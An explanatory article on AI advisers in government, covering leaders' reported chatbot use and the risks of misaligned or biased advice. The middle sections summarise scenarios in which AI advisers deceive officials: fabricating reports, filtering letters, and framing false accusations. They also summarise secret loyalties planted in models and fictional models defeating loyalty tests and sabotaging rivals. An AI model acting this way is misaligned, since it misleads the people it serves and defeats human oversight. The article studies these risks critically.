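# AI advisers in government: the risks of misaligned systems and of gradual bias in official reasoning

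## How leaders and officials use AI advice

An AI adviser is an AI system whose output informs an official's decision, whether that output is a recommendation, summary, draft or forecast. The best-known AI advisers are large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to answer questions fluently in ordinary language. Most people use them through chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Since 2025 several heads of government have acknowledged using these products in their work. Government use of AI is much wider, ranging from one official's chatbot to automated procedures that sort thousands of letters.

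People worry about two different faults in AI advisers, misalignment and bias. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This can happen because developers train a language model on examples rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply look up what the training has produced. Model bias is a systematic tendency in a model's answers towards certain values, framings or conclusions, and it implies no hostile aim. A model that always describes a tax cut by its effect on growth, and never by who gains from it, is biased in this sense even if every sentence it produces is true.

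How much harm either fault could do depends partly on how much officials defer to the adviser, meaning that they accept its conclusions because of their source, without judging the reasons themselves. Deference is often sensible. Ministers defer to their lawyers every week, and government would stall if they didn't. But officials who defer will accept bad conclusions that they might have rejected if they had weighed the reasons.

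### Four kinds of use

Uses of AI in government differ in how much the system influences a decision. It has little influence when an official only looks up a fact. Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator from Alabama, consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*. A wrong answer about a statute or a budget line can mislead him, but anyone who doubts it can check the source in a few minutes.

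Parliaments have been quick to use AI to summarise and filter material so that busy people can read it. The Italian Senate uses it to group similar amendments and flag likely filibusters, reports Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* Drafting gives AI more influence, because a draft sets the structure and much of the wording before anyone has debated them. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which writes the country's laws, has tested a system that produces first drafts of the notes explaining each clause of a bill. Stokel-Walker also reports that the US federal government plans to use Gemini to speed up deregulation, including by drafting supporting text for new rules.

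When most people hear "AI adviser", they picture a system that recommends a course of action. An official describes a problem, asks what to do, and accepts, amends or rejects the advice.

Summarising can be at least as dangerous as recommending, because a summary is harder to question. A minister who receives a recommendation knows that she has received one, so she can ask for the reasons and put the same question to somebody else. A summary looks like the facts themselves. She does not know what the system left out, so she does not know what to ask about. To check the summary fully, she would have to read the original documents, which is the work it was meant to save her.

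The British government uses a tool called Consult, part of an in-house suite called Humphrey, to sort replies to public consultations into themes. For a recent review of the water sector, officials ran more than 50,000 responses through it. According to the government, as reported by Stokel-Walker, the sorting took around two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. That is about a second and a half per response. If the 22 hours are the experts' total working time, they cannot have reread every response, and must have checked a sample or whether the themes looked right.

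That may well be good enough. People reading 50,000 letters also get tired and skip things. But suppose that 500 of the replies came from people with private wells, who raised a problem nobody in the department had thought of, and that the tool filed them all under "water quality". The minister would never hear about the problem, even though nobody had advised her to ignore it, and the file would contain no rejected argument for anyone to reconsider later. Stokel-Walker argues that once officials use such a tool for consequential decisions, the method of filtering becomes part of the decision. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, a British body that researches Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still need to check whether the themes and sentiment are accurate.

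An AI's description of a situation can also lead to a military decision, even when the AI recommends nothing. Two Democratic congressmen, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, have cited a reported case in which a US intelligence report that relied on a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. According to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they described a near-miss in which the military had prepared to intercept the ship, though by their account the chatbot had supplied only a wrong fact about it.

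### Presidents, prime ministers and ministers

In December 2025 Donald Trump met Elon Musk at the White House and reportedly spent hours asking Grok about his presidency, his legacy and how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. *What Trump Has Built*, a TIME magazine profile (Cortellessa, 2026), bases this account on one unnamed official who attended the meeting. *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, as the official recalled, Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and answered that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. US forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and many Venezuelans did celebrate. The official also said that Trump thought Grok "ingenious".

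No one has established that Grok's answer made any difference. Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro*, a Romanian report drawing on the Spanish news agency EFE, notes that TIME's reporting does not indicate that Grok recommended the capture. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) also found no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation. The timing is another reason for caution. According to IBTimes UK, the meeting took place when Washington had designated Maduro's government a terrorist organisation, set up a maritime blockade and launched a military campaign against drug cartels. The president was also already considering a capture when he asked how people would react to one.

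Still, Trump asked for a forecast rather than a fact, and a forecast comes close to a recommendation when it answers the main objection to a plan. One obvious reason not to seize a foreign leader is that his people may resent it, and Grok's answer, as the official recalled it, removed that reason. The forecast also turned out to be right, which may have raised Trump's opinion of Grok more than it should have, since it is not hard to predict that people will celebrate the fall of a deeply unpopular ruler.

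Trump has said little about how he uses AI. When reporters aboard Air Force One asked him, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that," according to The Korea Times. Raskin and Garcia have since demanded that the White House preserve his chatbot records.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published his consultation with Gemini. On 2 October 2026 his government opened a Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, part of an overhaul that took independent investigative powers away from prosecutors. The agency's chief, Kim Ji-yong, sat in on a Cabinet meeting on 20 October. Heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away from these meetings, and the opposition objected that the agency might one day have to investigate the president. Lee replied the next day with a post on X headed "I asked Gemini". The text cited the constitution and the Government Organization Act, which places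 the agency under the president's authority, and called the objection sophistry.

Opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and got answers that suited them. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) describes several examples. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party, the main opposition party, asked whether Kim Ji-yong's attendance could undermine confidence in the agency's neutrality, and said Gemini answered that it could create a perception of compromised independence. Yoon Sang-hyun, a member of parliament from the same party, told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance "inappropriate". His colleague Na Kyung-won accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

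Her charge is plausible but cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the public evidence. Lee's post, reproduced in full in UDN's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯 反對派：乾脆讓AI做總統* (2026), includes the answer but not the question. The conflicting replies may have resulted from framing or from chance, since chatbots can respond differently to identical questions, as the Carnegie Endowment researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler have noted. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear, could have added to either. Some of the answers are also compatible, since the law may allow the agency's chief to attend Cabinet even if his attendance damages public confidence in him. Lee and Kim Jae-won seem to have asked about different things, and each presented his answer as though it settled the whole dispute.

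Lee said in his defence that he already knew the law and had quoted Gemini to show how basic his critics' error was. His press secretary, Sung Ki-hong, said that the president "only checked facts on laws with the AI". Lee's claim to have known the law fits the record, because he had been calling for the chiefs to attend since January, long before the post. Sung's account is incomplete. Alongside the articles of law, the post argued that excluding the agencies would turn them into a sanctuary beyond democratic control, which no statute says. Lee used Gemini partly to look up the law and partly to draft a polemic, and the chatbot's name made the polemic seem more neutral.

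The row changed nothing in practice, and Kim attended Cabinet again on 27 October, according to The Korea Times' *Investigation body chief attends Cabinet meeting for 2nd time amid controversy* (2026). The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* reports that Lee said before taking office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis. That older remark may be a better guide to his habits. If it is still true in office, the chatbot shapes what he knows before any dispute begins, and posts on X will not show this influence.

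Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, told the business newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French chatbot, if only for a "second opinion". He wanted to know what others had done and whether his government should consider the exact opposite of its plan. According to Euronews, his spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, said that the prime minister used the tools for general analysis and first assessments, and that no security-sensitive information went into them.

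Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, criticized Kristersson's practice. She told the newspaper Dagens Nyheter that an AI system holds no political opinion of its own and reworks the views that went into its training. She also warned that the more someone relies on such a system for simple things, the greater the risk of trusting it too much. The practice still has some merit, since good advisers urge leaders to ask for the case against their own plans. It is not known whether it changed any Swedish decision, because Kristersson named none.

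In Britain, chatbot use by technology ministers changed within a year. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice and to ask which podcasts he should appear on. According to a freedom of information response reported by Tech.eu (2026), his successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used no chatbots for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025. The Tech.eu report does not link Kyle's queries to a particular policy.

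His successors' abstention is also less complete than it sounds. Narayan does use ChatGPT privately for "core research" and background information, and he brings what he learns to his job. A government spokesperson said that officials also use a range of AI tools to support the work that the two ministers direct. A minister who never uses a chatbot may therefore base a decision on a paper that a chatbot helped to write.

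Some governments have given an AI system a public role of its own. Romania's ION, in 2023, and Albania's Diella, in 2025, were mostly symbolic appointments. Such titles attract attention, but a system's influence on decisions depends on how officials use its output. An ordinary chatbot that a head of government consults in private may have far more influence than a system with an official title.

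### Ordinary officials

AI use is more routine and much more common below the level of ministers. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI "use cases", and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 entries from 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the number in 2023. Many of the entries concern back-office work, but 170 at the Department of Justice support law enforcement, and 166 at the Department of Veterans Affairs support health and medical services.

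Agencies report these figures themselves, some offices are unsure what to include, and Brookings thinks clearer guidance probably explains part of the growth. Five large agencies account for over half of the total. Among the use cases with a listed stage of deployment, nearly 60% are still pilots or haven't reached the pilot stage. The count also doesn't measure how often American officials take advice from AI, since one entry might cover a forecasting model with three users and another a chatbot open to a whole department.

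Federal agencies marked 445 of their AI use cases, about 12%, as "high-impact", a label that the Trump administration applies to systems whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. The Biden administration's standard was broader, covering systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Brookings found that agencies downgraded 32 use cases between 2024 and 2025, including some that use machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the system was not the principal basis for a decision.

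The rules can miss the influence of summarising and filtering. A tool that ranks threats for an agent to read about can shape everything the agent does that day, yet avoid the stricter "high-impact" label because the agent makes the final decision. Even among systems with that label, more than 85% of those in use lacked some of the information about risk controls that the White House budget office requires.

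The armed forces and civilian departments use the same commercial models that the public does. The Defense Department used Claude, through its contract with the software company Palantir, in the operation that captured Maduro, according to Wall Street Journal reports cited by Brookings. In June 2026 the head of the Pentagon's AI department said that the military had used Grok in the war against Iran to help deploy forces and select targets, Antena 3 reported. The Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services also use Grok, to varying degrees, according to FedScoop.

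The British government expects officials to use AI. Projecting from early use, it claims that Consult's approach could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year if scaled up across government. If that projection is even roughly right, officials will read far fewer of the public's letters themselves and will learn what most of them contain from software.

Critics see two risks in using AI advice. A misaligned system that leaders trust could lead a state into catastrophe, and the biases of widely used models could slowly change how officials reason without anyone intending it.

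## The case that a misaligned adviser could lead a government into catastrophe

Some AI safety researchers think a government could suffer a catastrophe by trusting a capable AI adviser whose aims differ from its own. Officials would make the harmful decisions themselves, lawfully and in good faith, because the system's earlier advice had usually been right.

The worry is older than ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about AI "persuasion tools" in 2020 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes was moderately confident that powerful persuasion mattered, but unsure whether to count it as a separate threat or as one example of how hard it is to give AI the right aims.

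*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, applies the worry to government. Its author had run several tabletop exercises in which players act out the arrival of very advanced AI. Once the AIs in the game outperform people at all remote work and make AI research go a hundred times faster, the players must decide how persuasive the AIs have become. The author thinks most players guess too low.

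The author claims that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly outside what they would normally consider, such as turning against a trusted colleague, but not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

### From useful advice to control

The post's main example is a busy politician whose AI adviser falsely tells him that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining him. He has reason to listen because he once dismissed the AI's warning about a problem with an infrastructure bill, and his state spent $40 million on emergency repairs while his approval rating collapsed. The AI then spent hours helping him recover.

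Over the following month, more evidence against the human adviser turns up. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has often been absent and has left much of his work to his own AI. A think tank report, which the politician's AI fabricated, has graphs that purport to show how bad the adviser's foreign policy advice has been. Angry constituent emails, only some of them from real people, arrive about the issue he told the politician to ignore. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, his AI gives him the weakest counterarguments available.

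The argument behind this story starts with why an official would trust an AI adviser. The post lists influences on people's beliefs, including a source's past record, the opinions of colleagues and authorities, repetition, self-interest and the effort a person puts into finding the truth. A very capable AI adviser would have an advantage on almost all of these. It would have been right many times before, colleagues would rely on it too, and it could present a request as good for the politician's voters and his re-election. The author thinks a person's determination to check would be the hardest thing to overcome, but expects most officials not to make the effort.

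This is the best supported part of the argument, because officials already defer to human advisers with good track records and are adopting AI quickly. As the post notes, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that his department would "very soon" have the world's leading models on all its networks, including classified ones.

A reader commenting on the post pointed to a British case in which police barred Israeli football fans from a match, citing an earlier visit to Britain that an AI had invented. The local police chief resigned. The case suggests that false output from today's AI systems can find its way into serious decisions. But the error was accidental, and anyone can check whether a football match took place.

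As a politician comes to rely on an AI to sort his messages and summarise his papers, the AI increasingly decides what he sees. If someone who knows the truth writes to him, the AI may leave the letter out or summarise it uncharitably. Asking for opposing arguments does not help if the same AI chooses them. The Swedish prime minister's requests for a second opinion would not protect him from a chatbot that was trying to mislead him.

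An AI could do almost all of this without telling an outright lie. The author suspects that it could often persuade people by highlighting some true evidence and ignoring the rest, but does not argue for this at length.

The people around the politician might still correct him, but they use the same AI. In the story, six other sources have already corroborated the false claim, and all six trace back to one system. Suppose the politician initially sees a 2% chance that his adviser is disloyal, and each report is three times as likely to reach him if the adviser is disloyal as if he is loyal. Six independent reports would each triple the odds, raising his estimate to about 94%. If all six repeat a single source, they count as one report, and his estimate should be about 6%. He can't easily tell whether the reports are independent, because they come from different people in different words.

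The post gives a less certain account of how the AI would arrange such agreement. It concedes that mass persuasion is harder if the separate copies of an AI have no shared memory, though copies could coordinate through shared documents. They could spread some falsehoods without coordinating, because copies of one model have the same dispositions. A hundred officials who separately ask about the same treaty could all get the same slant. But producing a forged think tank report at the right moment takes planning across several offices, and the post mostly assumes that the AI could do it.

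Officials could refuse to trust the AI, but the author thinks they would fall behind officials who trusted it, much as a company slows down when it puts more constraints on its employees. Two AIs might also contradict each other in front of an official, who might then investigate and lose faith in the one that lied. But he might equally dismiss the contradiction as an ordinary mistake, switch his trust to the other AI, or grow suspicious of both and lose ground to less suspicious rivals.

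The post supports this claim only by comparison with companies, and politics does not obviously work the same way. Politicians rarely lose office because they took an extra week over a personnel decision. A leader could follow the AI on a thousand routine matters and still insist on slow, independent checks before she sacked anyone or moved troops. These checks would be a small burden. According to the post, however, she might not recognise when she needed one, because the false claim would come in the same helpful tone as the true ones, many of which had also been surprising.

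The AI would not need to deceive officials often. It could give honest advice for years and mislead them on a few decisions, while officials would have to stay alert the whole time. This asymmetry doesn't explain how a few bad decisions would add up to a catastrophe. A critic who replied to the post asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that human advisers, with their own biases, would not have brought about anyway. The author had no particular guess, but suggested that many decisions might be harmless individually and catastrophic together, and that losing a trusted adviser could be one of them.

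The claim that a misaligned adviser could lead a government into catastrophe is the least developed part of the argument. The decisions most likely to have that result are probably those about AI itself. If an AI adviser influences who audits it, which rival products the government buys and what happens to officials who raise doubts about it, each decision makes the next one harder to reverse. A bad decision about a bridge does not have this effect, because engineers can still tell the official who made it that the bridge is failing.

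The critic also thought that "persuasion" was the wrong word. The critic agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer on every question of strategy to AIs as capable as those in the tabletop exercise, but attributed this to the AIs' competence. The author had already granted most of the point, saying that the AIs might not need to be that good at persuasion, because their influence would come mainly from earned trust and control over information. If they are right, an AI with no special talent for argument could still be dangerous, as long as officials deferred to it.

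The author acknowledges that the post's assumptions are pessimistic. The author expects the AIs to be at least as good as the best people at making decisions, and assumes that developers struggle to train AIs to do what they want, that different AIs may collude, and that nobody has taken precautions. Towards the end, the author relaxes some of these assumptions and lists measures that might help. Governments could avoid giving an AI one huge memory shared across departments, and could place AIs with conflicting aims where they can catch each other's lies. Outside researchers could test models for honesty and widely publicise any lies they find.

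The author doubts that developers could fix the problem by training the AI to seek the truth, because an AI that is already lying to officials has presumably kept its bad aims through earlier training. This is fair reasoning about an AI that is hostile to begin with, but the author does not try to show that an AI adviser would be hostile. The author assumes, for simplicity, that the AI is trying hard to convince people of certain false things.

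### Where a hostile aim could come from

An AI might acquire a hostile aim in training without anyone intending it. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that an agent can pursue almost any long-term aim more effectively if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. So if people create agents much more intelligent than themselves, and the agents' objectives turn out to be wrong, those agents would plausibly have reason to seek power over people. They could seek it as a means to their objectives, without anything like hatred or ambition.

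Even well-meaning developers could produce an adviser with the wrong objectives. They reward behaviour that looks good to them, so training could produce either an honest model or one that is honest only when somebody might check, and the two would look the same in every case the developers check. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity* argues that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely unless developers take specific countermeasures.

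An AI adviser that sought power in this sense might only recommend, repeatedly, that the department put more of its work through the adviser. Officials would find this hard to object to, because giving more work to an efficient system is often justified.

This argument is theoretical and concerns systems more capable than those officials use now. The evidence from present models is mixed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that extremely misleading output is common on very hard tasks, but it reports no observed cases of models, or at least Anthropic's, lying in a direct and obviously intentional way.

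People could also deliberately build a hostile aim into an AI adviser. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson and co-authors, focuses on dangers of this kind. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state once AI surpasses the top human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking. According to the report, the people most likely to try are the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

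One of their methods would be a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition that someone plants in a model so that it serves his interests. Like a human spy, the model would appear to follow the law and help its users, but would quietly favour that person when it had the chance.

A foreign state might plant a secret loyalty by tampering with a model's training data, a scenario the LessWrong post also includes. But Forethought argues persuasively that leaders inside AI companies present the greatest risk. At present, a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would need engineers to build it, and any of them could refuse or report him. Once AI systems do the engineering, he could give them the order without any other person knowing. The loyal systems could then build the same loyalty into later generations, including those used in ministries and armed forces.

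Forethought cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, as proof that secret loyalties are not mere speculation. The demonstrations show that a model can have a concealed disposition, but they fall far short of showing that a secret loyalty could guide a model sensibly through thousands of unforeseen political situations, pass from one generation of models to the next and go undetected in every test. Forethought says that all the coup risks it describes depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of 2025.

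Owners can also change a model openly. A company can rewrite its chatbot's standing instructions, as xAI has done with Grok, or revise the model specification, a document that describes how the model should behave. Officials who use the chatbot will then get different advice, perhaps on the same day, without anyone having to persuade them one by one. The researchers quoted in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, warn that very persuasive AI could consolidate influence among people who are already powerful, but add that cheap access could help small charities and public defenders compete.

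The government itself could be the owner who makes the change. Forethought imagines a popular president announcing that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch. He demands that they put his directives first and make only minimal checks on whether an order is legal. Officials resign and the media protest, but the plan goes ahead. The president gains from the AI in this scenario, while citizens and the officials who used to be able to refuse him have reason to fear it.

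A chief executive could also disclose only part of a change to a model's specification. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that these specifications are long and often vague about what a model should do when its instructions conflict. He could alter the internal version so that the model resolves conflicts in his favour, and publish a summary that leaves this out. Colleagues who noticed might be loyal to him or feel unable to do anything.

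Open changes to an AI system, such as a company tilting its chatbot towards its own view of energy policy, need no scientific breakthrough. Outsiders have a fair chance of spotting such changes, which will usually do less harm than hidden ones. The worst outcomes require an aim that is both extreme and hidden, so the theory of power-seeking and the possibility of secret loyalties are more relevant to them.

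These two dangers depend on opposite assumptions about alignment, the work of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. An AI is likely to acquire a hostile aim by accident only if alignment is hard, whereas planting a secret loyalty is useful only if alignment works well enough to make that loyalty reliable. Someone who is optimistic about alignment therefore has less reason to fear an accidentally hostile AI but more reason to fear a secretly loyal one.

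This is partly why Forethought says that the risk of a coup does not depend on whether alignment succeeds. If alignment fails and nobody notices, a leader might seize power with AI systems that he wrongly believes are loyal to him, and then lose power to them. A hidden aim, whether accidental or planted, is dangerous only while people cannot reliably find out what aims a model has.

### AI advice in AI 2027 and a later scenario

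Much of the thinking about misaligned advisers takes the form of stories. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain whose AI systems, named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, learn to do AI research and quickly surpass people at everything else.

*AI 2027* presents a scenario that its writers developed by starting from the present day and repeatedly asking what would happen next, drawing on trends, war games and comments from experts. They call it their best guess and say they aimed at predictive accuracy, but stress that it depicts only one of many possible futures. The scenario has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the US government takes partial control of AI development in time. In the "race" ending, misaligned AIs escape all human control.

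AI advice plays its largest part in the race ending, where the misaligned AI achieves many of its goals through politics and persuasion. The United States keeps racing China, even though the Chinese leader would make large sacrifices to stop the race.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later published a story in which the AIs do serve a human. OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He first discusses company policy with it, and then whether he could plant a secret loyalty to himself in the company's models. The more they talk, the more convinced he becomes that it would work. He disables some of the company's monitoring, using an investigation into spies as cover, and copies of Agent-3 retrain the models on doctored data. The next model, Agent-4, appears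 to follow OpenBrain's published rules but actually serves him.

The government then sets up an oversight committee, and several members consider grabbing more power for themselves. Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. The advice itself is good, because members of an oversight committee should not try to seize control of an AI company, and an honest adviser would tell them so too. Someone who read the transcript might find nothing wrong except that Agent-4 emphasized the risks a little too much.

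Agent-5, which Agent-4 builds, removes its rivals by helping persuade the government to put the country's computing power into a single project. Rival companies suspect that Agent-5 has a hidden loyalty and demand to test for it, but Agent-5 defeats the tests. Officials attribute the remaining complaints to envy and consider it unthinkable to give up the most powerful AI during a race with China. Agent-5 also advises nearly every ambitious person on speeches and decisions. It gives slightly better help to the chief executive and his allies, and it subtly sabotages his rivals at important moments. Eventually he holds the real power behind the president and replaces the president's advisers one after another.

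These stories can show that the steps of an argument fit together without an obvious contradiction, and they can suggest what to watch for, but they are not evidence that any of this will happen. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely, because the whole story comes true only if every detail does. The later story explicitly assumes that alignment succeeds, that people still cannot reliably assess an AI's aims, and that one company has a commanding lead and a power-hungry chief executive. It acknowledges some tension between the first two assumptions. If nobody can tell what aims an AI has, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of having given it the right ones.

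The same writers point out that the chief executive has this problem himself. If he were using a loyal AI, events would look the same from outside as if a disloyal AI were using him, until it turned on him. They hope this will deter people from trying.

Members of the group guess that, if the world avoids a takeover by AI itself, there is a 2% to 20% chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator. The wide range reflects how little anyone knows. They also think that a government that took the danger seriously could prevent secret loyalties considerably more easily than misalignment, for instance by using tamper-proof systems to oversee all employees of AI companies, including chief executives. Laws and audits can restrain a person who wants to plant a loyalty, but nobody yet knows a sure way to keep wrong aims from arising in training.

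### How much a good record proves

The politician in the LessWrong post trusts his AI because it has usually been right. Simple arithmetic shows when such trust is reasonable.

Suppose a leader has an AI adviser that was right on 95% of the yes-or-no questions he could later check, and a human adviser who was right on 80%. The two now disagree about a question he cannot check. If their mistakes are independent, only the AI is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of all cases, and only the human is right in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. The AI is therefore right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, or about 83%, so on the record alone he should follow the AI.

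Now let d be the chance that the AI lies on this particular question, and suppose that when it lies it always gives the wrong answer. With probability 1 − d it is honest, and the figures above apply. With probability d it is lying, and the human adviser contradicts it whenever he is right, which is 80% of the time. The odds that the AI is right become:

0.19(1 − d) to 0.04(1 − d) + 0.8d

Suppose an AI adviser lies with probability d, is right 95% of the time when honest, and is always wrong when lying. It is then right 0.95(1 − d) of the time overall, which equals the human adviser's 80% when d is 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 16%. Above that, the human adviser is more likely to be right.

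| Chance that the AI lies on this question | Chance that the AI is right when the two disagree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 16% | 50% |
| 30% | 33% |

The politician cannot work out d from the AI's record. He can rule out an AI that lies at random, because one that lied on 16% of all questions would be right only about 80% of the time, and he would notice. But a selective liar tells the truth whenever he could check the answer, so it would be right on 95% of checkable questions, exactly like an honest AI. Since the two would produce the same record, he has no reason to favour either explanation, however many questions the record covers. If he thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that he had a selective liar, he should still think so after years of excellent advice.

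The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions. For example, the 83% depends on the two advisers making their mistakes independently. If the AI went wrong only on hard questions that the human also got wrong, an honest AI would be right every time they disagreed. The 16% does not depend on independence, because it compares only how often each adviser is right overall.

This depends on the human adviser staying just as accurate when the AI lies, which he will not if he gets his own information from the same AI. If he is right on only 40% of the questions on which it lies, the threshold rises to about 27%. Worse, he will repeat most of the lies, so the politician will see two advisers who agree, without the disagreement that might have prompted him to think about d at all.

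A lying AI also has to know the right answer and which questions people will never be able to check. The second is hard to know because governments keep archives, officials write memoirs, and a claim that nobody could verify in March may be easy to verify by June. Even occasional misjudgments would spoil the AI's record. The argument therefore applies mainly to very capable systems that are good at judging what their users can find out.

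The 16% threshold is also calculated as if the two possible mistakes were equally bad. If wrongly following the AI is three times as bad as wrongly following the human, as it might be when the AI recommends a war that nobody can undo, the threshold falls to just under 3%. For decisions like that, even a small suspicion justifies siding with the less accurate adviser, or at least waiting.

In the politician's case, neither record helps much. His longtime adviser would deny the accusation whether or not it was true, so the adviser's 80% record on other questions is not a reason to believe the denial. The politician should ask somebody who has no stake in the answer and did not get it from the AI.

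His estimate of d should come from evidence about the system, such as tests of its behaviour, who trained it and what they stand to gain. It should also vary with the question. An AI that serves a company's interests has little reason to lie about flood defences but good reason to lie about that company's contract, so a cautious minister could follow its advice on floods and get advice on the contract elsewhere. This would work well against a crude loyalty, but less well against the adviser in the LessWrong post, because a question about whether a colleague has been disloyal does not look like a question about AI.

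## The case that model biases could slowly change how officials reason

AI advice could also change a government without any hostile aim. Suppose thousands of officials consult the same model every day, and it gives slightly more weight to certain considerations. Each official's work would still pass a colleague's review. But after some years the government as a whole could weigh those considerations more heavily, without any minister, voter or engineer having chosen the change.

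A fair account of rent control, for example, covers its effect on the building of new flats, the position of existing tenants, the cost of enforcement and the income of landlords. A model might usually begin with new building and reach existing tenants in its fourth paragraph. An official could defend that order, but if every brief in the housing ministry follows it, ministers may come to think of rent control mainly as a question about construction.

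Model biases could slowly change how officials reason even if nobody trusted the model very much. The housing official could be influenced just by relying on it in a hurry, without having to believe a false accusation as the politician in the LessWrong story did.

### How a slant would enter official work

A chatbot can influence officials before they form an opinion, when it lists the options. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day using Claude to structure his thoughts. He gives it unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three further ideas, thinks about the result, and usually repeats this four or five times. Yet his ministry answered a freedom of information request by stating that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*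 by AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group with offices in Germany and Switzerland. The group finds it hard to see how such use could fall outside his job.

Wildberger does much of the thinking himself, and this is probably a better way to use a chatbot than asking it for a decision. But the chatbot supplies the headings under which he sees his own ideas, and some of the ideas too. Human advisers also frame issues for ministers, but a minister usually has several advisers, who frame issues differently.

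AlgorithmWatch ran small tests using requests like those officials might write. In one, a chatbot answered two emails asking what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. It wrote to the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and to the office of Friedrich Merz, a conservative who is now chancellor, that it favoured caution. Both replies expressed medium confidence. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the two emails also expressed different worries, and the instructions asked the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test is therefore weak evidence about the effect of party names, but better evidence that asking for an "evidence-based" answer does not stop a chatbot from agreeing with the person who asks. AlgorithmWatch did not find the effect every time.

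In another test, a model rated the same argument for nuclear power 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university research institute, and 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation that campaigns against nuclear power. Many people would rate the argument higher coming from the foundation, since an argument that has persuaded its usual opponents may be unusually good. If an official used this model to sort submissions, it would give lower scores to those from people who had changed their minds.

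The email test suggests sycophancy, which would leave the parties as far apart as they were or push them further apart. The case for gradual drift depends more on slants that stay the same whoever asks, like the order of topics in the rent control brief.

Once a chatbot has produced a draft, its wording has an advantage over any alternative, because anyone who changes a sentence has to think of a better one and perhaps defend it. Merz has said he was astonished by what an AI tool offered when he tried it on a pension bill, "even down to specific wording".

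Drafts can also carry assumptions that readers do not notice. *ChatGPT for President!* (2025) compared politicians' texts with texts by ChatGPT-4 on the same subjects, and found that the chatbot's contained more presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "We must stop wasting money on buses" presupposes that we are wasting money on them. A reader may disagree about cutting the spending but accept without thinking that it is wasteful. The study used few texts, and its results may partly reflect its prompt. But if drafts written for a ministry had this habit, their assumptions could go unchallenged, because people there argue mostly about what a paper proposes.

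Researchers call the reliance of many users on one system "algorithmic monoculture", and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites work showing that it can produce correlated errors and decisions. Governments rely on disagreement between departments. A treasury and a housing ministry normally see rent control differently because they employ different kinds of people and answer to different groups. A cabinet can learn from their argument. If both ministries start from similar drafts, they may agree sooner without good reason, a risk that AlgorithmWatch also raises.

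Later officials then consult AI-assisted documents as a record of the past. DSIT, Britain's technology department, has a tool called Parlex that searches and analyses parliamentary records to help officials plan policy. Users can follow its links to the original records to check what a speaker said, but not whether a chatbot drafted it. Developers also train new models on public text, which includes speeches, guidance and laws. Some years later, a model's bias could therefore look like evidence of how governments usually think.

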